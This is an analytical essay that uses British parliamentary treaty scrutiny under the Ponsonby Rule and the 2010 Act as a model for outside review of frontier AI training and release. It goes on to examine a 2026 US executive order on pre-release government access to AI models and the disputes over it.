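# Treaty Review in Parliament as a Model for Outside Scrutiny of Frontier AI Training and Release

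## The Ponsonby Rule and the decisions of an AI developer

The Ponsonby Rule is a British practice under which the government shows Parliament each treaty it has signed, then waits 21 days before binding the country to it. Arthur Ponsonby, a junior Foreign Office minister, announced it in 1924. Parliament can object during that time, but the government does not need its approval and goes ahead if Parliament does nothing.

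A company that builds the most capable AI systems also decides in private whether to train a model, use it internally and release it, and these decisions affect people who had no part in them. The treaty procedure is one worked-out way to let outsiders see such a decision before it takes effect, and it has been practised for a century. The comparison is analytical, since nobody appears to have proposed the Ponsonby Rule by name for AI.

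### Signature and ratification

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States usually commit themselves to one in two steps, signature and ratification. Negotiators settle a text, and representatives of each state sign it. Signature approves the wording, but the treaty is not yet legally binding, as Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties* explains. States become bound later by ratification, which the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in the copy UNHCR hosts, defines as the international act by which a state establishes "its consent to be bound by a treaty". Between signature and ratification, each government has time to seek approval at home and to change its laws where the treaty requires it. Some treaties take effect on signature, and the Ponsonby Rule does not cover those.

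*The Governance of Britain*, a 2007 UK Government consultation paper on limiting ministers' powers, describes how Britain ratifies a treaty. The Foreign Secretary, or occasionally the prime minister or the monarch, signs a ratification document. Officials then deposit it with the state or organisation that administers the treaty, and the date of deposit normally counts as the date of ratification. The paper adds that national parliaments do not ratify treaties in the international sense, although some countries use the word for a domestic vote.

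British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that once belonged to the monarch personally and that ministers now exercise in the Crown's name without needing an Act of Parliament. The Foreign Secretary is responsible for concluding treaties even when another department leads the negotiation, according to the Foreign Office (FCDO) guidance *UK Treaties*. A House of Lords committee reported in 2019, in *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties*, that the country was party to more than 14,000 treaties and normally negotiated around 30 new ones a year. The committee criticised Parliament's powers of scrutiny as inadequate but accepted that making treaties is the government's job.

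Somers-Joce's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties* sets out a limit on the prerogative. A treaty does not become part of domestic law by itself, and ministers cannot use prerogative powers to alter a statute, so they need Parliament's cooperation if keeping a treaty means changing an Act. Ratifying before legislating could put the country in breach of its obligations, so the government's practice is to have the legislation in place first. Before 1924, Parliament's power over a treaty therefore depended largely on whether the treaty needed a bill or public money. A promise of military support might need neither when ministers made it.

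### What Ponsonby promised

The Treaty of Lausanne, the peace settlement with Turkey after the First World War, needed a bill. Among other things, it created a tribunal for certain contract disputes between British and Turkish nationals, which could not work without legislation. The parties signed the treaty on 24 July 1923, but more than eight months later Britain had still not ratified it. Labour had since formed its first government, and Ponsonby, its Under-Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs, had to take the bill through the Commons, although his opponents had negotiated the treaty.

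On 1 April 1924, after briefly explaining the bill, Ponsonby told the House that the constitution did not require a government to submit most treaties to Parliament before ratification. Treaties were usually formally published only after ratification, so members could find themselves discussing terms that already bound the country. He said that in future the government would lay (formally present) "on the Table of both Houses of Parliament every Treaty, when signed", for 21 days, and only then ratify and publish it (Hansard, 1924).

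The government also promised time to debate important treaties. Because it could not decide by itself which treaties were important, it would find time whenever the opposition or any other party formally asked.

Ponsonby feared secrecy. Fowler (2018), in *Parliamentary consent to treaty ratifications*, traces the reform to his years in the Foreign Office at the turn of the century and to his reading of the diplomatic crises before 1914. He had come to see foreign policy as a closed system that excluded Parliament. In a 1915 pamphlet he named "the secrecy of governments and the ignorance of the governed" among the main causes of the war. His campaigning against the war took him from the Liberals to Labour and so, indirectly, into office. The Spectator (1924) ended its report of that week's debate with his claim that the new practice would make secret treaties impossible.

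Publication alone would not have fully addressed that fear, since governments can also commit a country without signing anything. Ponsonby therefore said that the government, while in office, would also tell the House of all "agreements, commitments, and understandings" that might bind the nation to act in certain circumstances, even where no document existed. He was thinking of understandings that might amount to "an obligation of honour".

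The 1915 pamphlet had demanded Parliament's express consent to every treaty and commitment, but in 1924 Ponsonby asked for less. He said resolutions approving each treaty would be cumbersome and would load the House with unnecessary business, so "the absence of disapproval may be accepted as sanction". Under this negative procedure, a decision goes ahead unless the reviewer objects in time, whereas affirmative approval requires the reviewer to say yes. In Fowler's reading, Ponsonby cared mainly about giving Parliament information and time, and much less about creating a vote for or against.

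The official notes in the UK Government's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* (2010) confirm that a House's vote against ratification had no legal effect under the Ponsonby Rule. The bill under debate that day gave Parliament a stronger check. It let ministers make detailed rules by order, but required them to lay each order before Parliament, and either House could secure the order's annulment within 21 days. Ponsonby's practice for treaties also allowed 21 days, but gave neither House a power of annulment.

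Ponsonby had considered putting the practice into an Act but rejected the idea. He argued that a later Act could always undo it and that the attempt would drag the House into a quarrel over the Crown's prerogatives. He thought rules based on usage alone were the most durable in the British constitution. He may also have had a practical reason for announcing the practice as he did. Fowler reports, from a biography of Ponsonby, that he knew the subject lay outside the bill but feared that a minority government with a crowded programme would give him no other chance to raise it. Ponsonby conceded that he could not bind future governments. The next one abandoned the practice before the year was out, though Labour restored it in 1929.

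The first opposition speaker to reply took the statement to mean that the government would make no important agreement without the House's approval, and asked whether this covered German reparations and the Russian debt. The prime minister shook his head. If the House was not to approve beforehand, the speaker asked, "what is the good of it at all?" Ponsonby's best answer was in his own speech, which said that publicity and the opportunity for criticism were the valuable part. The main disagreement in 1924 was whether notice without a veto is worth having, and it would be the same for any similar rule for AI.

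The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 made the Ponsonby Rule law. A Foreign Office minister restated this in a parliamentary answer (Parallel Parliament, *Treaties*, 2026).

### From training plan to public release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer makes a series of decisions, some formal and some hardly noticed outside the team that makes them. This process has no equivalent of a treaty's signature and ratification.

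In the first stage, planning, senior management commits the money and the chips, while research leads decide how much data to use, how large to make the model and how long to train it. An informed reader can learn a good deal from the plan before any model exists. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"? (2025)* recommends looking at the developer's forecast of the model's capability alongside the expected length of the run, the computing power and the size of the dataset. Researchers have found regular relationships between these quantities, called scaling laws, so a reviewer would have reason to question a modest forecast for an enormous run. The contents of the dataset also matter. A model trained on biological sequences, for example, may have abilities useful for both medicine and weapons. Early notice could also help national cyber agencies protect the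 data and the computers from spies and saboteurs.

The training run is the computation that produces the model. Avin's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* distinguishes training for broad competence, on a very large and general body of data, from later specialisation and from training for specific behaviour. The later rounds often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that meet some standard. The people in charge of the project decide whether to continue, change course or stop. They can test intermediate versions, so the evidence about the model improves during the run, but outsiders do not normally see this evidence.

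Internal testing and internal use tend to overlap. While some staff measure what the model can do, including how it could be misused, others may already be using it to write code or carry out research. This use is called internal deployment, and it can begin without any public announcement. Managers decide who may use the model, which of the company's systems it may access, and which test results would be bad enough to hold it back.

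Release begins when the model becomes available outside the company. The developer may first give access to selected partners, such as business customers or independent testers. It chooses the partners and sets the terms, and they decide only whether to accept. For a public release, senior management decides the date, the safeguards and the form. If the company offers the model as an online service, it keeps the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, on computers it controls, and can later restrict or withdraw the service. If it publishes the parameters as open weights, anyone can download them and the company cannot get them back.

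The developer decides at each stage, except where a law or contract gives someone else a say. Before 1924, ministers were in a similar position over treaties that needed no bill, but they answered to Parliament for the rest of their conduct, and the Commons could bring down the government by a vote of no confidence. Ponsonby was giving more information to a body that already had power over him. A private developer answers to its board and investors, so a reviewer of its models would need authority, most obviously from legislation, before notifying it could have the same effect.

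It is also less obvious when AI development would pause for review. A convenient time to review a treaty is between signature and ratification, when its text is finished but not yet binding. AI development has two rough counterparts to this interval. Before the training run, the developer can still cancel at little cost, but the reviewer would have only a forecast to read. Before public release, the reviewer would have a model to test, but the developer has already spent the money and may have been using the model for months. A rule that applied only to release would not cover internal use, much as a rule confined to signed treaties would not have covered the unwritten understandings that worried Ponsonby.

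### Seven working parts

UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, a guide for members, describes how a treaty currently moves from being laid before Parliament to ratification under the 2010 Act. Each step raises a question for anyone designing a similar rule for AI.

| Working part | For a treaty | The question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The government signs a treaty that is subject to ratification | Which act starts the process: the training plan, a set amount of computation, first internal use or release? |
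| Document | The treaty's text, with a memorandum explaining it | What can a developer show before the model exists, and how much of it can be public? |
| Reviewer | Both Houses of Parliament | Who has both the authority to object and the skill to judge a model? |
| Clock | 21 days on which Parliament sits | How long does a useful review take, and what happens if the reviewer needs more time? |
| Objection | Either House resolves that the government should not ratify | Does silence let the developer proceed, or must the reviewer say yes? |
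| Override | A minister lays a statement of reasons; after a Commons objection this starts a new 21-day period, and the Commons may object again | May a developer proceed after giving reasons, and can any reviewer keep refusing? |
| Exception | In exceptional circumstances a minister may ratify without laying the treaty first | What counts as urgent, and who decides: the developer or someone outside it? |

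Some AI proposals answer these questions differently. The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator to license models at three points, beginning with a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, and they could not start training until the regulator had explicitly approved. Avin's blueprint goes further and would make it a serious crime to train a model in the most dangerous category.

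The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that is closer to the Ponsonby Rule. Its central requirement is a compulsory evaluation before release by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead, just as if the evaluation had found nothing wrong. Notice, a fixed period and the lack of a veto are also the main features of what Ponsonby announced. But CAISI would have to carry out technical tests within the period, while Parliament only has to read a text and may choose to do nothing. The Institute's criticism is that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

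## The 21-day procedure, step by step

Part 2 of the 2010 Act delays only ratification, which must wait until ministers have completed a short series of steps. Section 25 lists the documents whose deposit or delivery counts as ratification: an instrument of ratification, accession, approval or acceptance, or a notice that the country has completed its domestic procedures. Before then, ministers can still announce the treaty and prepare the laws it will need. A rule for AI would have to define the act it delays just as exactly, since a developer could carry on with everything else during the wait.

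### From laying to ratification

A minister lays a copy of the treaty before both Houses with an explanatory memorandum, and publishes the treaty in whatever way the minister thinks appropriate. The first waiting period, called period A, lasts 21 sitting days and begins on the first sitting day after the minister lays the treaty. If the minister published the treaty late, period A would still end on the same date, but the government could not ratify the treaty until it had been published.

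UK Parliament's *Calculation code comments Scrutiny end date for treaties* sets out the count as a short computer program. The program starts at zero on the day the government lays the treaty, then checks each calendar day in turn, adding one if both Houses sit and stopping at 21. If it reaches dates for which the Houses have not yet announced their sittings, it displays an error message instead of an end date. A government can therefore lay a treaty without knowing exactly when it will be able to ratify it.

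If neither House resolves against ratification during period A, ministers may ratify without a vote in favour. They do not have to, and the Act sets no deadline for their decision. In exceptional cases, section 22 lets a minister skip the whole procedure.

### When a House objects

The effect of an objection within period A depends on which House makes it.

If only the Lords objects, a minister must lay a statement that, in the minister's opinion, the treaty should still be ratified, and explain why. Ministers may then ratify it without a second waiting period. This applies only if the Commons has not objected during period A, so ministers would presumably have to wait for that period to end.

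If the Commons objects, with or without the Lords, the minister's statement starts period B, another 21 sitting days beginning on the first sitting day after the minister lays it. Only the Commons can object during period B, and ministers may ratify if it does not. If it objects, a minister may lay another statement, which starts another period B. The UK Government's official notes confirm that this can happen again after any later objection. The Act does not limit the number of statements or objections, so a Commons majority that kept objecting could delay a treaty indefinitely.

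As section 20 is worded, a single Commons objection can delay ratification longer if MPs vote late in period A, because the minister can lay the statement without waiting for that period to end. If the Commons objected on the fifth sitting day and the minister replied that afternoon, period B would run from the sixth day to the 26th, and the objection would delay the earliest date for ratification by only five sitting days. If the Commons objected on the 21st day and the minister again replied at once, period B would run to the 42nd, a delay of 21 sitting days.

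The Act sets no standard for the minister's reasons, and they don't need approval from anyone outside the government. After a Commons objection, the constraint on ministers is the second waiting period, when MPs can read the reasons and object again.

### Who can add time

Section 21 lets a minister extend period A by up to 21 sitting days. To do so, the minister must lay a statement before the period ends, and must also publish it. The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* confirm that a minister can extend the period more than once. The power does not apply to period B, which stays at 21 sitting days.

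Neither House can extend the period itself. MPs can pass a motion asking for more time, but the government does not have to act on it or even acknowledge it, according to UK Parliament's *Question on motion calling on the Government to extend objection period A*. PoliticsHome reports, for example, that the government refused a request to extend the period for the Chagos Islands agreement, although it recognised the high level of public and parliamentary interest.

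In March 2026, Lord Hannay, a member of the Lords International Agreements Committee, asked the government to grant one extra period of 21 days as a general rule, unless an overriding national interest prevented it (debate transcript in Westminster Brief's *UK-India*, 2026). Ministers would then have to justify refusing an extension, whereas Parliament now has to persuade them to grant one. If an AI rule copied section 21 as it stands, the developer under review would alone decide whether its reviewer could have more time.

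### Why 21 sitting days is not three weeks

Section 20 defines a sitting day as one on which both Houses sit. In most weeks both sit only from Monday to Thursday, so 21 sitting days usually take a little over five weeks if there is no recess. The count stops during a recess, even if only one House is away.

Two treaties that ministers laid in 2026 show how far the length can vary.

| Treaty | Laid | Sitting days that counted | Period A ended | Calendar days after laying |
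|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-India trade agreement | 21 January | 22–29 January (5), 2–12 February (8), 23 February–5 March (8) | 5 March | 43 |
| UK-EU agreement on Gibraltar | 14 July | 15–16 July (2), 1–15 September (11), 12–22 October (8) | 22 October | 100 |

The January count is simpler. Ministers laid the India agreement on a Wednesday, and the first sitting day was the Thursday. The Lords planned to rise on 12 February and return on 23 February, according to the recess dates in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 21st May 2025* (2025). The official end date of 5 March fits those dates if no Friday counted as a sitting day. Without the recess, the period would have ended a week earlier, 36 days after ministers laid the agreement.

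The Gibraltar agreement is an example of a count that began just before the summer recess. UK Parliament's *Agreement, done at Brussels on 14 July 2026, in respect of Gibraltar* (2026) gives its end date in a timeline. The count reached two days, then stopped for more than six weeks when MPs left for the summer on 16 July, a date they had known since February, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 12th February 2026* (2026) records. It stopped again from 16 September to 11 October. The Lords' recesses began later, on 24 July and 18 September, according to UK Parliament's *Recess dates and non-sitting periods*, but days when only the Lords sat did not count.

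Two Fridays did count because both Houses sat. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists both as sitting on 4 September, and the UK Parliament listing for 11 September does too, with private members' bills (bills from individual members) in the Commons. Without those two Fridays, the period would have run into the last week of October.

Counting only sitting days protects the reviewer, because a government cannot use up the period while Parliament is away. It also makes the wait hard to predict. The 21 days took more than twice as long for the Gibraltar treaty as for the India treaty, for reasons unrelated to how difficult either was to assess. An AI regulator with permanent staff would not need to stop for recesses, so it could count ordinary working days and give the developer a fixed date.

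### The UK-India agreement

The UK-India Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement lowers tariffs and covers areas such as services and government purchasing. The two governments signed it on 24 July 2025, after negotiations that began in January 2022. Ministers gave both Houses an informational copy that day, but this did not start period A. The UK Government's *UK India CETA draft explanatory memorandum* stated that the 2010 Act procedure would begin only after the government had met its duties under two other Acts, on agriculture and trade.

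Ministers published the text early because they had promised to. In June 2021 Lord Grimstone, then a trade minister, told the Lords that the House would see a trade agreement after signature, and that ministers would formally lay it only after committees and expert advisers had examined it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 24th June 2021*, 2021). Grimstone set out the arrangements in a 2022 letter to the chair of the International Agreements Committee, and the Department for Business and Trade has since confirmed by letter that they still apply to every free trade agreement that requires ratification. Ministers also undertake to consult on their negotiating objectives and publish them, to give written updates during the talks, and to let committees question the chief negotiators in private.

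Kemi Badenoch, a later trade secretary, also promised a gap of at least 10 sitting days between the government's report under section 42 of the Agriculture Act 2020 and the start of period A, as the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade reports in *Badenoch writes to committee chair to promise greater role for scrutiny*. For India, the government based its section 42 report on independent advice from the Trade and Agriculture Commission and two food standards agencies, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament.

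The main dates come from UK Parliament's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days after signature |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | Signature; both Houses receive an informational copy | 0 |
| 9 September | Lords International Agreements Committee opens its inquiry | 47 |
| 30 October | Ministers lay the Trade and Agriculture Commission's advice | 98 |
| 25 November | Ministers lay the section 42 report | 124 |
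| 9 December | Lords committee holds its last evidence session | 138 |
| 21 January 2026 | Ministers lay the treaty under the 2010 Act | 181 |
| 9 February | General debate in the Commons | 200 |
| 4 March | Debate in the Lords | 223 |
| 5 March | Period A ends | 224 |

The statutory period therefore took up 43 of the 224 days between signature and the end of scrutiny, less than a fifth. Most of the detailed work came before it. The Lords committee's report, published by UK Parliament, records five evidence sessions with 15 witnesses, including the trade minister and the chief negotiator. The committee also received 38 written submissions and met with businesses. It sent its report to be printed on 26 January, the second sitting day of period A. In the Commons, the Business and Trade Committee published *UK-India Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA)* (2026) just after midnight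 on 21 January, the day before the count began. This left period A mainly for the two Houses to debate conclusions their committees had already reached.

The Act's own timetable would not have allowed this. A speaker in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* told the Lords that it was "frankly impossible" to review a significant treaty in depth in 21 days. A committee has even less time, because it must report early enough for the House to debate. Hannay, who called the limit "absurdly short", said that the committee had once had to report on a treaty without taking any evidence. In a letter of November 2025, however, the UK Government called the Act an effective and robust framework, though it also quoted the committee's view that the modified process for trade agreements had produced more substantive reports. The India dates support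 the committee, since nearly all the evidence-taking fell outside the period that the Act guarantees.

The early-publication promise covers only free trade agreements. Ministers laid the Gibraltar agreement on the day they signed it, which a minister in Westminster Brief's *Gibraltar* called "the earliest possible opportunity". Laying a treaty immediately also starts the count immediately, though it may look more open than waiting six months. The Lords European Affairs Committee had to fit its formal inquiry into period A, although the summer recess gave it far more calendar time than it would have had in spring. For an AI model, too, when the reviewer first receives the evidence could matter more than the official length of the review.

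A drawback of early scrutiny is that circumstances can change after the reviewers have finished. On 27 January 2026, one day after the Lords committee sent its report to be printed, the EU and India concluded negotiations on their own trade agreement. That agreement might affect how much British exporters would gain, but the committee had no time to analyse it in detail. Under the Act, new facts do not restart period A, and only a minister could have added time. This problem would be more common with AI, because a developer may keep training or modifying a model after giving notice.

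On 19 January, two days before laying the treaty itself, ministers laid regulations to apply its chapter on government purchasing. By informal convention, such regulations come after the treaty's 21 days. In Westminster Brief's *Procurement Act 2023 (Specified International Agreements and Saving Provision) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), the minister defended the exception by saying the government wanted to bring the agreement into force as quickly as possible. The early regulations broke no rule in the 2010 Act, which delayed only ratification.

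### No guaranteed debate or vote, and no power to amend

Either House can object, but the Act does not guarantee it a debate or a vote. According to UK Parliament's members' guide, an MP who opposes a treaty can table a type of motion called a "prayer". The government does not have to find time for it within the 21 days. A prayer from the official Opposition is more likely to be debated, and the Opposition can use some of its own allotted time. A backbencher's prayer is unlikely to be debated unless many other MPs sign it. If the 21 days end before a vote, the treaty goes ahead as if nobody had opposed it.

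On 6 January, the Business and Trade Committee recommended that MPs debate the India agreement during period A on a substantive motion, which asks the House to take a position. The Commons instead held a general debate, which did not decide whether to ratify the agreement. In Westminster Brief's *UK-India Free Trade Agreement*, the minister tells MPs that this fulfilled his guarantee of a debate during the statutory period. The Lords approved a motion to "take note" of the agreement, which expresses no view for or against it.

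The regulations on government purchasing faced a stricter test than the treaty, which could be ratified without a vote in favour. Ministers laid the regulations under the affirmative procedure, so Parliament had to approve them before that chapter of the agreement could change British law.

A negative procedure works only if people who object can get a decision before the deadline. In the Commons, they depend partly on the government whose treaty they oppose. An AI regulator would be better placed if it could issue an objection on its own authority, without asking the developer for a hearing.

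Parliament also has no power under the Act to amend a treaty. A resolution has legal effect only if it opposes ratification, so neither House can strike out a clause or approve the treaty on conditions. Any change to the text would need the other state's agreement. The Lords committee regretted that the India agreement left out legal services and that the government had not concluded an investment treaty alongside it, but it still welcomed the agreement and asked ministers to help exposed industries and keep talking to India. It had commented on the negotiating objectives in July 2022, when ministers could still have changed what they asked for.

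This restriction has less justification for AI, because a developer can usually add a safeguard, restrict who may use a model or postpone releasing its parameters without another party's consent. A reviewer that could only accept or reject the whole plan might allow a flawed release because the flaw seemed too minor to justify rejection, even though a specific condition would have fixed it.

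## From voluntary practice to binding rule in Britain and the United States

Until 2010, British ministers showed treaties to Parliament because earlier ministers had promised to. No court could make them do it, and a new government could stop. Stanley Baldwin's Conservatives did stop after taking office in November 1924, and Labour revived the practice when it returned to power in 1929. Conservative, Labour and coalition governments then kept to it for 81 years.

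### How the practice lasted without a statute

The most likely explanation is that ministers gave up little by following the rule. They lost some secrecy and accepted a few weeks' delay, but they still decided whether to ratify. A vote against a treaty had no legal effect, and a government with a Commons majority could expect to win the vote anyway.

The main parties also took turns in office, so ministers who had to show their treaties to the opposition could expect to be in opposition one day and want to see the other side's treaties. Any breach would have been easy to spot too, since anyone could compare the dates on which ministers laid and ratified a treaty. The practice was less than a year old when Baldwin's government dropped it, and only Labour had promised to follow it, so none of these pressures had had time to build up.

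Governments added to the practice without legislating. According to the UK Government's notes on the 2010 Act, ministers laid each treaty before Parliament for at least 21 sitting days as a Command Paper, a type of official government document. From 1997 they routinely attached a memorandum explaining the treaty's effect. For more than 70 years before that, members had no guarantee of an official explanation with the text.

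In October 2000 the government also promised, in reply to a report by the Commons Procedure Committee, that it would normally provide an opportunity to debate a treaty that raised major political, military or diplomatic issues. Both the select committee responsible for the subject and the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of committee chairs, had to ask for the debate. On paper this was narrower than Ponsonby's promise to find time whenever any party formally asked, but it gave a role to committees that had examined the treaty and did not depend on party leaders wanting a debate.

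### Why Parliament legislated, and what changed

In July 2007 the British government published a Green Paper, a document that sets out proposals for discussion. The paper argued that Parliament should have a right to scrutinise treaties before ratification, and proposed formalising the procedure for doing so.

A consultation followed from October 2007 to January 2008. It invited comments on how to put the rule into law, so ministers had largely decided to do it. Their draft Constitutional Renewal Bill kept the 21 sitting days and based its exceptions on established practice. The bill's main addition was a consequence if either House voted against ratification. Parliament passed the final version in April 2010, shortly before a general election.

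The treaty provisions took effect that November under a new Conservative-led coalition. Lidington (2010), then Europe minister, listed the changes in a written statement, *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 (Ratification of Treaties)*. Most importantly, a vote by either House against ratification now had legal effect, because it stopped the government from ratifying immediately. The Act also narrowed the definition of a sitting day and required a minister who bypassed the procedure in an exceptional case to tell Parliament why.

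Ponsonby was right that Parliament could always repeal a statute, but repeal takes a public vote in both Houses. Baldwin's ministers could end the voluntary practice by themselves, and did so after taking office in 1924. The government that took office in 2010 brought its predecessor's statutory rule into force.

### Executive Order 14409

The nearest counterpart for AI is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can impose duties on private companies only with a basis in statute or the Constitution.

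The order followed a warning earlier in the year from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company said that its new model, Mythos, was very good at finding software flaws, and that malicious hackers could use this ability against critical networks. Defenders could use the same ability to find and repair the flaws first if they had the model before attackers did. The order therefore provides for giving some organisations early access to powerful models. Its examples of infrastructure operators that might need such tools include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

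The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the full text. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare two things. One was a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. The other was a voluntary framework, designed with developers, under which a company could:

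- ask the government whether a model under development was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model before releasing it to others;
- work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would have early access.

The order describes the government's access as lasting "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period starts when the developer provides access, and the order sets no date for that. It ends with the planned release to those partners, which may come well before public release. Press accounts often blurred the two releases. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), for example, describes up to 30 days of vetting before public release.

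The words "up to" also make the 30 days a maximum, whereas Ponsonby's 21 days were a minimum, and ministers could not properly ratify sooner. A developer could hand over a model five days before its partners were due to receive it and still comply with the order. The order includes no procedure for the end of the period, so officials do not have to report or approve, and they have no formal way to object.

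Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft of the order, which Trump abandoned in May, gave reviewers 90 days, so the signed version cut their time by two-thirds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the review could leave gaps if it is too short to identify the risks, if major developers decline to take part, or if the criteria cover too few models.

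Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. The order's closing provisions add that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not use it to make officials finish within 30 days.

### What happened in June and July

On 5 June, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI would comply with the order. The agencies had not yet written the framework and had almost two months left to do so.

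Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos for the general public, at about the same time. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both. Export controls are legally binding limits on supplying sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The directive barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic took them offline for everyone to comply, a few days after their release. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

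Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch, but the government asked for a limited one. The company told the government who the partners were, and O'Brien reports that only customers the administration had approved could use the model. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays an account that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

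OpenAI said publicly that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, and called the limited launch a temporary step. Altman introduced the news on social media with the words "Bad news".

On the same day, the government partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, allowing Anthropic to supply it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a news report that on 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch" of GPT-5.6. The limited stage of GPT-5.6's release had lasted 12 days.

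Neither case followed the order's procedure. The restrictions on Anthropic's models came after release and relied on a separate legal power. Access to GPT-5.6 stayed limited after trusted partners had received it, by which time the 30-day window in section 3 would have closed. The order gives officials no role in deciding when a model moves from trusted partners to the public, but OpenAI waited for their agreement on that decision.

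### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. On 4 August the White House held staff-level meetings to go through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meetings agreed to the arrangement. Companies that were not invited did not learn what the framework contained.

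Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from unnamed people who attended or received briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither condition is clearly defined. Officials from several agencies would review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit ones that were nearly ready for release. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them.

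Nolan takes this last restriction to mean that a developer's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model during the review. The order does not mention internal deployment, but on this reading the framework would affect it, though only shortly before release.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and, according to Axios, explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Nolan points out that this excludes the releases that worry Washington most, those of Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

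The order classified the cyber test and its threshold but not the framework, which the White House nevertheless did not publish. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official, asked about this, told reporters that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework, in the Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). ARI had already argued in August that the rules could not protect the public if only technology companies knew them.

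Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed a freedom-of-information request for the text on 7 August and then sued to get it. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in September the group narrowed its request to four subjects, including the framework itself, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

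The government did have to list the records it was withholding. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps only part of the text is classified, or the official was being imprecise. The framework was still secret in early November. Another record is a draft executive order of 24 May, which according to the list includes discussion of legal authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

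### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

The administration presents all this as cooperation. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims licensing, and the White House said in June that it was continuing to collaborate with developers. On 29 September it added another agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories were the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, speaking at the event, praised the administration's preference for working with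 AI companies over regulating them.

Critics on both the left and the right see a licensing system that Congress never approved. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do, because the government now sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when a company may launch. It regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It takes the events of June as confirmation of its author's earlier argument, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would in practice be compulsory. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

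The administration's account fits the text of the order, which contains no penalty for declining to take part. It also fits the timing of OpenAI's initial agreement to the reviews, which came a week before the export controls on Anthropic and so cannot have been a response to them. A developer may have its own reasons to cooperate, such as learning about security flaws from government experts or avoiding blame for an attack. The exclusion of open-weight models is also odd if the aim was a general licensing system, since it leaves out some of the models that most concern officials.

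The launch of GPT-5.6 is harder to explain as simple cooperation. OpenAI publicly objected to the limits but accepted them two weeks after its chief rival, Anthropic, had lost the use of two new models. It then waited for clearance that the order does not mention. The critics' account explains this better, though the evidence about OpenAI's motives is circumstantial. The company might have accepted the request for commercial or reputational reasons even if the government had never acted against Anthropic.

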